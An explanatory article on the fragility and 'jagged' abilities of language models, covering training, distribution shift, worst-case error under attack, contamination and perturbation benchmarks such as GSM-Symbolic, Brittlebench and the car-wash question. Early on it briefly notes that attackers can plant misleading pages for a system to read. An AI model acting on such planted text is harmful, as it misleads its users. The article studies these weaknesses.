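# Whether AI systems are fragile outside narrow tasks: limits of judgement and ease of being fooled

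## What it means for an AI system to be narrow, fragile or fooled

Researchers call an AI system fragile, or brittle, when its performance drops sharply after a change that should not matter, or that a competent person would handle. Most of the current debate about fragility is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, the leading systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software from simple prompts, but they still produce false statements, and simple errors can derail them partway through a long project. Critics conclude from this mixed record that nobody should leave a consequential decision to such a system.

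### The claim and its four parts

In the strongest version of their case, critics argue that current AI has real skill, but only in scattered areas, and that a small change in the question or a person who wants the system to fail can push it outside them. They add that its answers sound equally assured inside and outside those areas, so whoever relies on them gets no warning.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, made nearly all of these points in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). She wrote that today's systems are inconsistent, lack a sense of when to be confident, are susceptible to manipulative prompting and struggle with tasks that differ too much from their training data. The announcement of the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), which the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge gave in February, lists similar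 faults in harsher terms, including "hopelessly inconsistent" and "comically suggestible".

The case bundles together four claims, and any of them could hold without the others.

One claim is that AI ability is narrow, though the meaning of "narrow" has changed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that people began to speak of "general" AI in reaction to older game-playing programs, which could beat Kasparov at chess but do nothing else. Language models can do many kinds of task, so the criticism now is that their abilities are jagged, meaning far more uneven than people's. They show expert skill at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy.

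A system is fragile if a small change to a task it can do makes it fail, which is different from being narrow. A pocket calculator is very narrow but not fragile, because it adds correctly whatever the digits are. A language model can do many more tasks, yet it may give a different answer when the user rephrases the question.

Another claim is that people can deceive these systems. A user may ask a question with a false premise, or an attacker may plant a misleading page where the system will read it. This differs from ordinary fragility in where the troublesome input comes from. A system can handle chance variation in its input and still fail when someone deliberately searches for its weaknesses.

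The last claim, that AI looks more capable than it is, concerns its users as much as the system itself. A tool that errs one time in five but flags its doubtful answers may be safer than one that errs one time in fifty but always sounds equally confident. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) suggested that AI tools might now hallucinate less (present fewer invented statements as fact) but express their remaining errors in more polished language. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer some quantitative support in *CogBattery*. They ran 54 language models through text versions of 13 tasks from cognitive psychology and compared the results with human data. Most models' stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones less well than people's did. Most models, including some that classified accurately, always placed the same wager on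 their answers. All 54 were open-weight (anyone can download them), so the result may not carry over to the strongest commercial systems.

### How language models acquire their abilities

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable values called weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion of them. In the first stage of training, developers feed the network passages of text with the next word missing. The network outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and a separate program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. In Mitchell's example in The Yale Review, the text stops at "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and a good model should make "deserved" likely and "grapes" very unlikely.

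Training reduces the average, over all the text, of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. This penalty is close to zero when *p* is close to 1, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. It doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so correctly predicting a common misconception lowers the penalty as much as predicting a fact with the same probability. To predict billions of passages well, however, a network has to learn a great deal about grammar and the things people write about.

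After this stage, a network continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on human feedback. Workers compare several responses to the same request, and the developers adjust the network towards the kind the workers preferred. This trains it to produce responses that the workers approve of. They mostly prefer accurate answers, but they can only reward accuracy they can recognise.

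A further stage of training uses problems that a computer can mark. The model attempts puzzles in mathematics and code, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, described this method, "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards", as the major new stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). It produces habits that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps. However, the method needs answers that can be clearly marked. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, explains that an answer in mathematics is right or wrong and code passes its test or fails, while the line is harder to draw in creative writing, philosophy and even some sciences. Developers can therefore push some abilities much further than others, which explains part of the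 unevenness of current systems.

In the interview with Patel, Sutskever also suggested that the people at each company who choose the practice problems may, without quite intending to, model them on the public tests they want the next release to do well on. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and is more likely to have the better career. He thinks current models resemble the first student. He offered this as a conjecture to explain why systems with excellent test scores can still, when a user asks them to fix a bug, replace it with a second bug and then bring back the first.

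Developers turn models into agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or email. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffolding, passes it the result of each step and prompts it for the next. An agent's early mistakes become part of the input to its later steps, as does any text it reads during the task, no matter who wrote it.

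### Average error, unfamiliar inputs and opponents

Reports of how good a system is nearly always give an average. Let *x* stand for an input and let ℓ(*x*) be the system's error on it, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If inputs turn up with probabilities *P*(*x*), the average error is the expected value

R(P) = Σ P(x) ℓ(x)

with the sum running over all possible inputs. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, estimates this number for whatever mixture of inputs its designers sampled. The number describes average-case performance, how well the system does on typical inputs.

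Suppose the system is then used on a different mixture of inputs, *Q*. Its average error becomes R(Q) = Σ Q(x) ℓ(x). Its error on each input is the same, but the weights in the sum are different. This difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it meets in use is called distribution shift. Take a hypothetical system that errs on 1% of routine cases and 40% of unusual ones. If 95% of the test cases are routine, the measured error is 2.95%. If only 60% of the cases in use are routine, the error rises to 16.6%. A good test score limits the possible error in use only to the extent that the two mixtures overlap, and it gives no guarantee for cases the test left out.

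Errors tend to be concentrated on unfamiliar inputs because training optimizes average performance. It adjusts the network's weights to do well where examples are plentiful and constrains them very little elsewhere. Training also leads a network to rely on any feature that happens to predict the answer. Mitchell describes in The Yale Review a network that classified photographs of skin lesions with high accuracy but was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture contained a ruler, because rulers appeared often in the training images of malignant lesions and not in those of benign ones. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. Relying on it doesn't lower accuracy on test images from the same collection, but it would cause errors in any clinic that photographed every lesion with a ruler. Language models show a similar pattern on at least one well-studied task, natural language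 inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that scores are high on test sets resembling the training material and drop quickly on sets from elsewhere.

An opponent changes the calculation more radically. Let *A* be the set of inputs that an attacker is able to submit. The relevant figure is then the largest error anywhere in that set:

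W(A) = max ℓ(x), for x in A

Worst-case error is 1 if a system fails on any input, however rarely that input would turn up by chance. A system that fails on one input in a thousand has an average error of 0.1%, which would satisfy most buyers. But an attacker who submits random inputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure within 1,000 tries and a 95% chance within 3,000. A real attacker, who learns from each response, should need fewer. Cutting the failure rate to one in ten thousand makes the random search ten times longer, but the worst-case error is still 1. So a steady fall in average error, the kind of progress benchmarks measure, is weak evidence that a system has become hard to fool.

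Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, shows in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that an average can mislead even when the inputs have not shifted and nobody is trying to fool the model. He pictures a bridge whose pylons are questions the model can answer correctly and whose planks are its guesses in between. The bridge alternates spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, so an engineer who lists the spans reports an average gap of 5 metres. But somebody walking across spends a fifth of the distance on short spans and four-fifths on long ones, so the average gap underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A walker who can only tolerate an average gap below 6 metres would wrongly decide to cross if they relied on the engineer's figure.

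In the full model, known questions are scattered at random along a line with average density λ. The average gap between neighbours is 1/λ, but the gap containing a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ, twice as long. Error is zero at a known question and largest midway between two, and it averages one-sixth of the gap's length. A user should therefore expect an error of 1/(3λ) on a random task, twice the 1/(6λ) calculated from the average gap. Adding knowledge, which Gans treats as equivalent to building larger models, lowers both figures but doesn't change their ratio. That would help explain why surprising failures persist while headline scores rise.

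The model is deliberately simple, and its central result depends on the assumption that the evaluator gives every gap equal weight. A benchmark that sampled tasks in proportion to real use would produce the user's figure. How close existing benchmarks come to that is an empirical question, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds what it calls an evaluation gap, in which systems often perform impressively in controlled tests but less well in real conditions.

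### Where the idea of jaggedness comes from

Long before today's chatbots, people had noticed that machines could do well at tasks humans find hard yet fail at ones humans find easy. The roboticist Hans Moravec noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation, while low-level perception took a great deal. The observation is now known as Moravec's paradox.

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment with management consultants. AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar, a pattern the researchers called a "jagged technological frontier". Karpathy coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" on social media in 2024. In a post that Metz quotes, he wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards and some fail catastrophically, and that one can't always tell in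 advance which will be which. He contrasted this with people, whose abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood.

That correlation explains why jaggedness matters for trust. An exam for human lawyers can test only a few skills because, in people, those skills are a fair guide to related skills it doesn't test. That inference is much less safe for a system that can solve Olympiad problems but also advise a user to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away when he needs to get his car there, as happened to one software engineer.

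### A way to measure it

In January 2026 a group at Google DeepMind proposed to put a number on all this. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start from the point that people are uneven too. They therefore call a model jagged only in so far as its peaks and valleys differ from those of a human population. For each task *i* they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread. The result, a z-score, is the number of standard deviations by which the model stands above or below the average person. They then clip it at a limit *C*, for instance 3:

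z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ))

Without the clip, one task at which machines are thousands of times better than people would swamp all the rest. The price is a ceiling that the group itself calls somewhat arbitrary. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across the *N* tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

*J* measures how much a model's performance relative to people varies across tasks, while the mean measures its overall level. A model that beat people by the same margin on every task would have a *J* of 0, as would one that trailed them by the same margin on every task.

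Their worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question American mathematics competition on which human entrants average 6.24 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. People average 64.2% on it, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean z | J |
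|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 points (z = +1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 points (z = +2.29) | 75% (z = +0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's standardised score in mathematics is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99, roughly the top 3% of a strong field. Its score in visual reasoning is (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02, roughly the bottom 16% of people. With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the scores, here 3.01/2, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 1.5 higher in visual reasoning, which narrowed the distance and lowered *J* to 0.91.

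These figures don't prove that models are getting smoother. Morris and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method, and two tasks can't establish a trend. The two z-scores also measure distance from different groups, because the mathematics baseline comes from competition entrants and the visual one from ordinary adults. Nobody can score above 15 on the mathematics test, which caps that z-score at 2.50. Once a model gets near the cap, almost any improvement in visual reasoning must lower *J*, whatever is happening to the model's other abilities. Even perfect marks on both tests would leave a *J* of about 0.47, because people's scores spread more widely on one test than on the other.

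A low *J* would answer only part of the critics' case, because the index compares average scores on different tasks. It does not measure what happens when somebody rewords a question or looks for a wording that makes the system fail. The group expects jaggedness to last, though it allows that this may be a passing phase on the way to more general systems. Metz reported that by April 2026 many of the weaknesses that Karpathy and others had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 had already disappeared.

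### Who holds which position

Disagreement about these failures often turns into disagreement about whether language models understand anything. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks they do. He argues that a system can become really good at predicting the next word only by understanding the text, so training for good prediction forces understanding. *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023) quotes this argument in order to dispute it. R&D World reported that Hinton has also dismissed as "nonsense" the idea that models store text and paste it together. His argument depends on there being no other way to predict well. If a network can get most of its accuracy from shortcuts, good average prediction doesn't show how much it has understood.

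The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, replied to a public attack from Hinton by defending his view that language models remain limited in their understanding of language. Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer, wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Their prediction leaves open what training on video or physical interaction might achieve. Mitchell infers from the strangeness of the errors that any internal models of the world these systems have are unlike ours, which is a weaker claim than saying they have none. Wooldridge stresses the systems' inconsistency and lack of engagement with the world, but he insisted that his lecture was not a critique of AI and called the systems remarkable, according to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge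 delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026). Researchers haven't agreed on what it would mean for a machine to understand, as Keyon Vafa told the Harvard Gazette in *Does AI understand?* (2025).

Sutskever has made statements that support both sides. In 2023 he said that a network learning to predict text was learning a model of the world and of the people in it. Two years later he told Patel that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called very fundamental. His reasoning bears on Moravec's paradox. He argues that evolution may well explain why people see and move so much better than robots, since their ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to develop these abilities, but that it can hardly explain why people also learn mathematics and programming so reliably from so few examples, because those skills are recent. He concludes that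 people probably have a better way of learning, and that a machine could in principle have it too.

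## Right answers that change when the question is reworded

An AI system can give the right answer without using the reasoning that justifies it. It may have relied on a shortcut or seen the same question during training. Either way, it does well on the test but may fail on a case that looks different. To check for this, researchers change how a question is presented without changing its answer, then count how many right answers become wrong.

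### How a network came to associate rulers with cancer

The skin-lesion network that Mitchell described in The Yale Review comes from a 2018 paper, and the people who trained it did not notice at first that it was relying on rulers. Developers train such a network on photographs labelled malignant or benign to output the probability that a lesion is malignant. The labels don't show which part of the photograph is the lesion, so a ruler at the edge can influence the weights as easily as the lesion's colour or outline.

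A much simplified version has a single weight *w* for the presence of a ruler. With the same logarithmic penalty that developers use for language models, each photograph containing a ruler changes *w* in proportion to

y − p

where *y* is 1 for a malignant lesion and 0 for a benign one. Suppose that ten photographs contain a ruler, that nine of those show malignant lesions, and that the network starts with *p* = 0.5 for all of them. The nine malignant cases each push *w* up by 0.5 and the benign one pushes it down by 0.5, a net push of +4. The pushes cancel out only once the average *p* for photographs with rulers reaches 0.9. If the network could already classify every lesion from its appearance, *p* would be close to *y* and the ruler would add almost nothing. So the ruler gets most of its influence from the lesions that are hard to classify by looking at them.

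Rulers appeared more often in the pictures of cancer because of how doctors work. *Principles, applications, and future of artificial intelligence in dermatology* explains this for pen marks, which it groups with rulers as misleading features. Doctors often mark the skin when they take a biopsy, and they mostly biopsy lesions they already suspect. A network that relies on the marks is therefore partly reproducing a doctor's earlier suspicion, which doesn't help a patient no doctor has examined.

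Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues (2020), in *What is AI?*, found that the studies comparing networks with dermatologists had generally trained and tested each network on the same collection of images. They warned that a bias in the images becomes apparent only on completely separate data. One network in their review had a reported area under the curve of 0.91, meaning it would rank a random malignant lesion above a random benign one 91% of the time. When other researchers tested it on 100 lesions from a collection that was new to it, it diagnosed 29 correctly. The two figures measure different things, and shortcuts may explain only part of the gap, since collections also differ in their cameras and patients.

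A more direct test is to add the suspect feature on purpose. Winkler, Sies and colleagues superimposed scale bars on close-up images of skin lesions and ran them through a neural network. The network still caught between 87% and 95.7% of the melanomas, but with four of the scale bars, it correctly classified only between 0% and 43.9% of the harmless lesions.

### Test questions in the training data

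Language models train on so much text that it may include questions and answers from the benchmarks researchers later use to test them, a problem called data contamination. A leaked question works like a shortcut, because its exact wording predicts the answer perfectly but is useless for any other question. A model can lower its training penalty by memorising the question and answer, just as it could by learning the method.

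Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of a benchmark and can solve a share *a* of the remaining questions by itself. Its score will be

c + (1 − c)a

A model that can solve 60% of such questions without having seen them before, and has memorised 30% of the benchmark, scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. On new questions of the same kind, it would score about 60%.

Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. The sharp fall at that date is strong evidence that the earlier problems were in the training data, although the later problems could have been harder.

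Rewording test questions detects only some cases where a model saw them in training. A model that has memorised a problem may still give the memorised answer despite a few typos, so a small drop in its score doesn't rule out that memorisation inflated the original score. Changing the numbers in the problem is a better test, because the memorised answer is then wrong.

### The kiwi problem

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a widely used set of more than 8,000 primary-school word problems, and used the templates to generate new versions. In some versions they also added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer.

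In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, since small ones count too. A solver that subtracts the five gets 185. In school problems, a number that follows "but" usually has to go into the calculation somewhere, so subtracting it would be a very effective shortcut on ordinary questions. (Tests of hidden constraints do the reverse, leaving out a fact that matters.)

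Mitchell reports that all the models Apple tested did substantially worse on such variations. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports that the largest loss from a single added clause was 65%. These results became a standard argument that language models match patterns instead of reasoning, but the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

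Golsefid tested somewhat later models on the same 100 problems, adding irrelevant but plausible sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, still did badly. It solved 89% of the original problems but scored only 0.68 with the distracting sentences, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The distractions had little effect on the better models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.95 with them and 0.94 without, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which is trained to work through problems in steps, scored 0.97 and 0.98. These results apply only to the sentences Golsefid added, which were not Apple's, and clauses as misleading as the one about small kiwis might lower scores more.

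### How far later models hold up

Golsefid's experiment used seven kinds of alteration, each at five levels. Six leave the correct answer unchanged: paraphrase, typos and other noise, changes of format, irrelevant sentences, non-essential padding and contradictory instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the correct response is to refuse or point out the problem.

A language model wrote 5,673 altered problems, and automatic checks rejected those that had lost their meaning or, in the unanswerable family, could still be answered. That left 4,473. For most families the level depends on how much of the text changed. If *T* is the combined length of the original and altered texts and *M* is the number of matching characters, the size of the change is

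s = 1 − 2M/T

The study combines the results into a measure called stability, Σ(correctness × *s*)/Σ*s*, which gives more weight to heavily altered problems. A model that handles small changes but fails on large ones has a lower stability than plain accuracy. The table gives plain accuracy for the original problems and stability for everything else.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
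|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typos and noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 |
| Format | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| Padding | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 | 0.776 |
| Contradictory instructions | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.561 |
| Unanswerable questions | 0.695 | 0.662 | 0.709 | 0.768 |

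The headline result looks much worse than most of this table. From the original problems to level 5, o4-mini's overall accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.65, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.94 to 0.46. The sudden fall at level 5 is partly due to the study placing questions with an impossible premise there (for example, somebody taking 14 apples out of a box of 10). The three commercial models recognised only 7% to 8% of these as impossible and did the arithmetic on the rest. The five levels of the unanswerable family are different kinds of question and are not ordered by severity, so the impossible premises could have been placed at any level.

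Accepting an impossible premise is a serious fault, but it isn't the kind of fragility where a model loses the right answer because the question was reworded, since the impossible premise changes the right answer too. The prompt told the models to return a number, but they still correctly declined to answer 92% to 95% of the questions with essential information missing. They were therefore able to refuse, and their trouble was in noticing that a premise was impossible. Phi-4 mini, the weakest model on the original problems, recognised 47% of the impossible premises, so this ability evidently didn't come with skill at arithmetic.

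All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Golsefid tested only primary-school mathematics. GPT-4o mini, one of the four, also graded the responses to unanswerable questions, and nobody checked a sample of its grades against human grades.

### Typos, quotation marks and paraphrases

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested stronger models on a wider range of subjects. Working mostly at Meta, they altered questions from eight public benchmarks in four ways:

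- word-level changes, such as typos, split or merged words and extra spaces
- padding, which puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines at the beginning and end of the prompt
- augmentation, which adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase
- paraphrase, for which they used GPT-4o

A language model judged samples of every type of change, and three experts also labelled samples of the types most likely to damage a question's meaning. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

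A low score on altered questions could mean that the questions are hard or that the model is sensitive to wording. To separate the two, the group recorded whether a model answered each question correctly under each alteration. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of *Y*, which measures how much the results vary, splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

V(item) is the variance between questions, after averaging each question's results over its versions. V(prompt) is the variance between versions of the same question, averaged over the questions. The brittleness score is V(prompt) divided by the total variance.

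In an invented example, two models each answer two questions, and each question is worded in four ways. The first model gets every version of one question right and every version of the other wrong. Its accuracy is 50% and its brittleness is zero, because wording makes no difference. The second model gets every version of the first question right and two of the four versions of the second, so its accuracy is 75%. The total variance in its results is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, of which 0.0625 lies between the questions and 0.125 between versions of the same question. Its brittleness is the share that lies between versions, 0.125/0.1875, or two-thirds.

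In most of the open-weight models, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance. The two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, had lower total variance, but wording still accounted for more than a quarter of it. These shares are upper limits because Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so the shares also include any random variation in how a model answers an identical question. A high share isn't always a bad sign. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, wording accounted for more than half of the variance, which the group attributes to models having become so good at the test that its questions now differ little in difficulty for them.

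The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret. The table shows them in percentage points for the two commercial models and three of the six open-weight ones. Each figure is the score on the original questions minus the score under the most damaging alteration of that type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
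| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest average drop of all eight models, which doesn't fit Romanou and colleagues' conclusion that commercial models are about as sensitive as open-weight ones. The conclusion is roughly true of Claude Opus 4.5 for word-level changes, where it lost 6.49 points and the open-weight models lost between 7.08 and 9.42. The difference is clearest with padding, where stray characters are added around the question. Both commercial models lost less than 2 points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost more than 21.

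Even modest drops can change which model looks best. A single type of alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Alterations also add up: when the group applied them in pairs to one small model, Qwen 3 8B, its accuracy on MMLU fell by as much as 45%, and the results depended on which alteration came first. Real users may produce such combinations fairly often, since they mistype and ramble in the same message.

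The main tests asked the models for little or no reasoning before they answered. This could make them look more fragile than they are in normal use, as the group acknowledges for GPT-5. However, when the group let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step on questions with the most damaging word-level changes, its average drop shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. This is hard to reconcile with how little typos affected o4-mini. The difference may arise because a primary-school problem contains enough redundancy for a careful reader to work out a garbled word, while a misspelt technical term in a graduate-level question is harder to recover.

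### A medical exam without the expected answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", leaving the question wording unchanged. A clinician then checked whether the new option was the right choice, and the 68 questions where it was were kept. Six models answered both versions, with instructions to reason step by step.

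Every model did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, fell from 92.65% to 83.82%, a loss of 6 questions out of 68. OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, fell from 95.59% to 79.41%. Llama 3.3 70B lost the most, falling from 80.88% to 42.65%, and the other three models lost between 26 and 37 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that reasoned through the question should have kept its score. They recommend using such systems only to support clinicians, with human oversight.

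With 68 questions, the individual figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop, for example, runs from 2.70 to 18.92 points. The researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the results don't cover newer models. An exam also can't show how patients fare when they use a model.

### Whether people would do worse too

A drop shows fragility only if a competent person would have coped with the change. The natural comparison is therefore between two drops. If *M* is a model's accuracy and *H* is that of people, with 0 for the original questions and 1 for the altered ones, the model's excess drop is

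(M₀ − M₁) − (H₀ − H₁)

Golsefid, Bedi and colleagues, and Romanou and colleagues all report how much models' scores changed when the questions were altered, but not how much people's scores would change. They checked that the altered questions still had the intended answer, but that doesn't establish that people would find them as easy as the originals.

The objection is strongest against the medical exam. Many exam questions ask for the best of the listed options, and a candidate who isn't sure can choose the most plausible one. Removing the right option makes that strategy fail. A student who is certain of 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, getting half of those right, would score 80%. On the altered exam, the student would still get the first 60% right, because they can see that the known answer is missing, but would pick a plausible wrong option for the rest. The score would fall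 by 20 points even though the student used no shortcut. The clinician's check also excluded 32 of the 100 questions, so this alteration often fails to produce a usable question.

Added difficulty can't easily explain all of the results, though. Another model started from the same score as DeepSeek-R1, 63 out of 68, but lost 23 questions on the same altered exam, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 6. The gap must come from a difference between the models, either in how much they relied on familiar answers or in how many of the original questions they had guessed.

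Typos and missing words slow people down too, so part of the accuracy drop from word-level changes in *Brittlebench* may reflect harder questions. A human reader would ignore a few quotation marks or blank lines around a question, so the large losses this padding caused in smaller open-weight models are the clearest case of fragility in these experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 lost very little accuracy to padding. Their largest losses came from garbled words, and it is unclear how much of that drop people would share.

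## Obvious details that crowd out unstated facts: the car-wash question

A model can fail on a short, clearly worded question when the answer depends on an unstated fact. This is most likely when the question contains a salient cue, a conspicuous detail that pulls the model towards a different answer. The best-known example dates from February 2026, when a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. The salient cue is the short distance, and the unstated fact is that the car has to be at the car wash.

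### What 53 models and 10,000 people answered

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model the question and had it choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. The test ran through Opper, a company that sells access to AI models and promotes its products in the post reporting the results. On the first try, 11 models correctly chose to drive. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, 33 were wrong every time and only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok 4.

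The reasoning in most of the wrong answers was that 50 metres is a short walk and walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but still chose walking. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first try, but for a bizarre reason. It argued that walking burns calories, that producing food takes energy, and that walking therefore pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats it made the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk.

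Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, put the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive, a higher score than 46 of the 53 models. (Wunderlich's post says 48, but its results list seven models above 71.5%.) GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, close to the human rate, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. The human figure reflects differences between people, some of whom may have tapped a button without reading, while GPT-5 gave different answers to an identical question. A developer who tried the question on GPT-5 once would have had a 70% chance of seeing the right answer and missing the fault.

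IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some people blamed the question for giving too little information. But the question says that the purpose is to wash the car, and most people worked out the rest, so this explanation isn't very convincing. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said instead that the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" mode switched off. Wunderlich's results partly support him. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Sonar Reasoning Pro was always wrong, and the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was always right.

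### How far the need for the car moves the answer

A model that answers "drive" may have taken into account that the car must be at the car wash, or it may just favour driving in questions of this kind. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that the two kinds of model give different answers only when the user doesn't need the car there. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the first kind will switch to "walk" and the second will still answer "drive".

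They began with seven open-weight models, because they could read the probabilities these models gave to each answer. They compared the two answers using log-odds:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means walking is the more likely answer, a negative score means driving is, and zero means the two are equally likely. Each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7, so at +2.2 walking is nine times as likely as driving, and at −2.4 driving is eleven times as likely as walking.

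With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8. The seventh, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six and averaged −2.4.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same with a question about going out for coffee, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. If the need for the car settled the answer, the car-wash score would be negative and hardly change with distance. In all seven models, however, it fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee score, and was lower by a roughly constant amount δ:

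s(car wash, *d*) ≈ s(coffee, *d*) + δ

The table shows results for four of the models. The last column gives the shortest distance tested at which each model favoured driving to the car wash.

| Model | Coffee at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average δ | Drives to the car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
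| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

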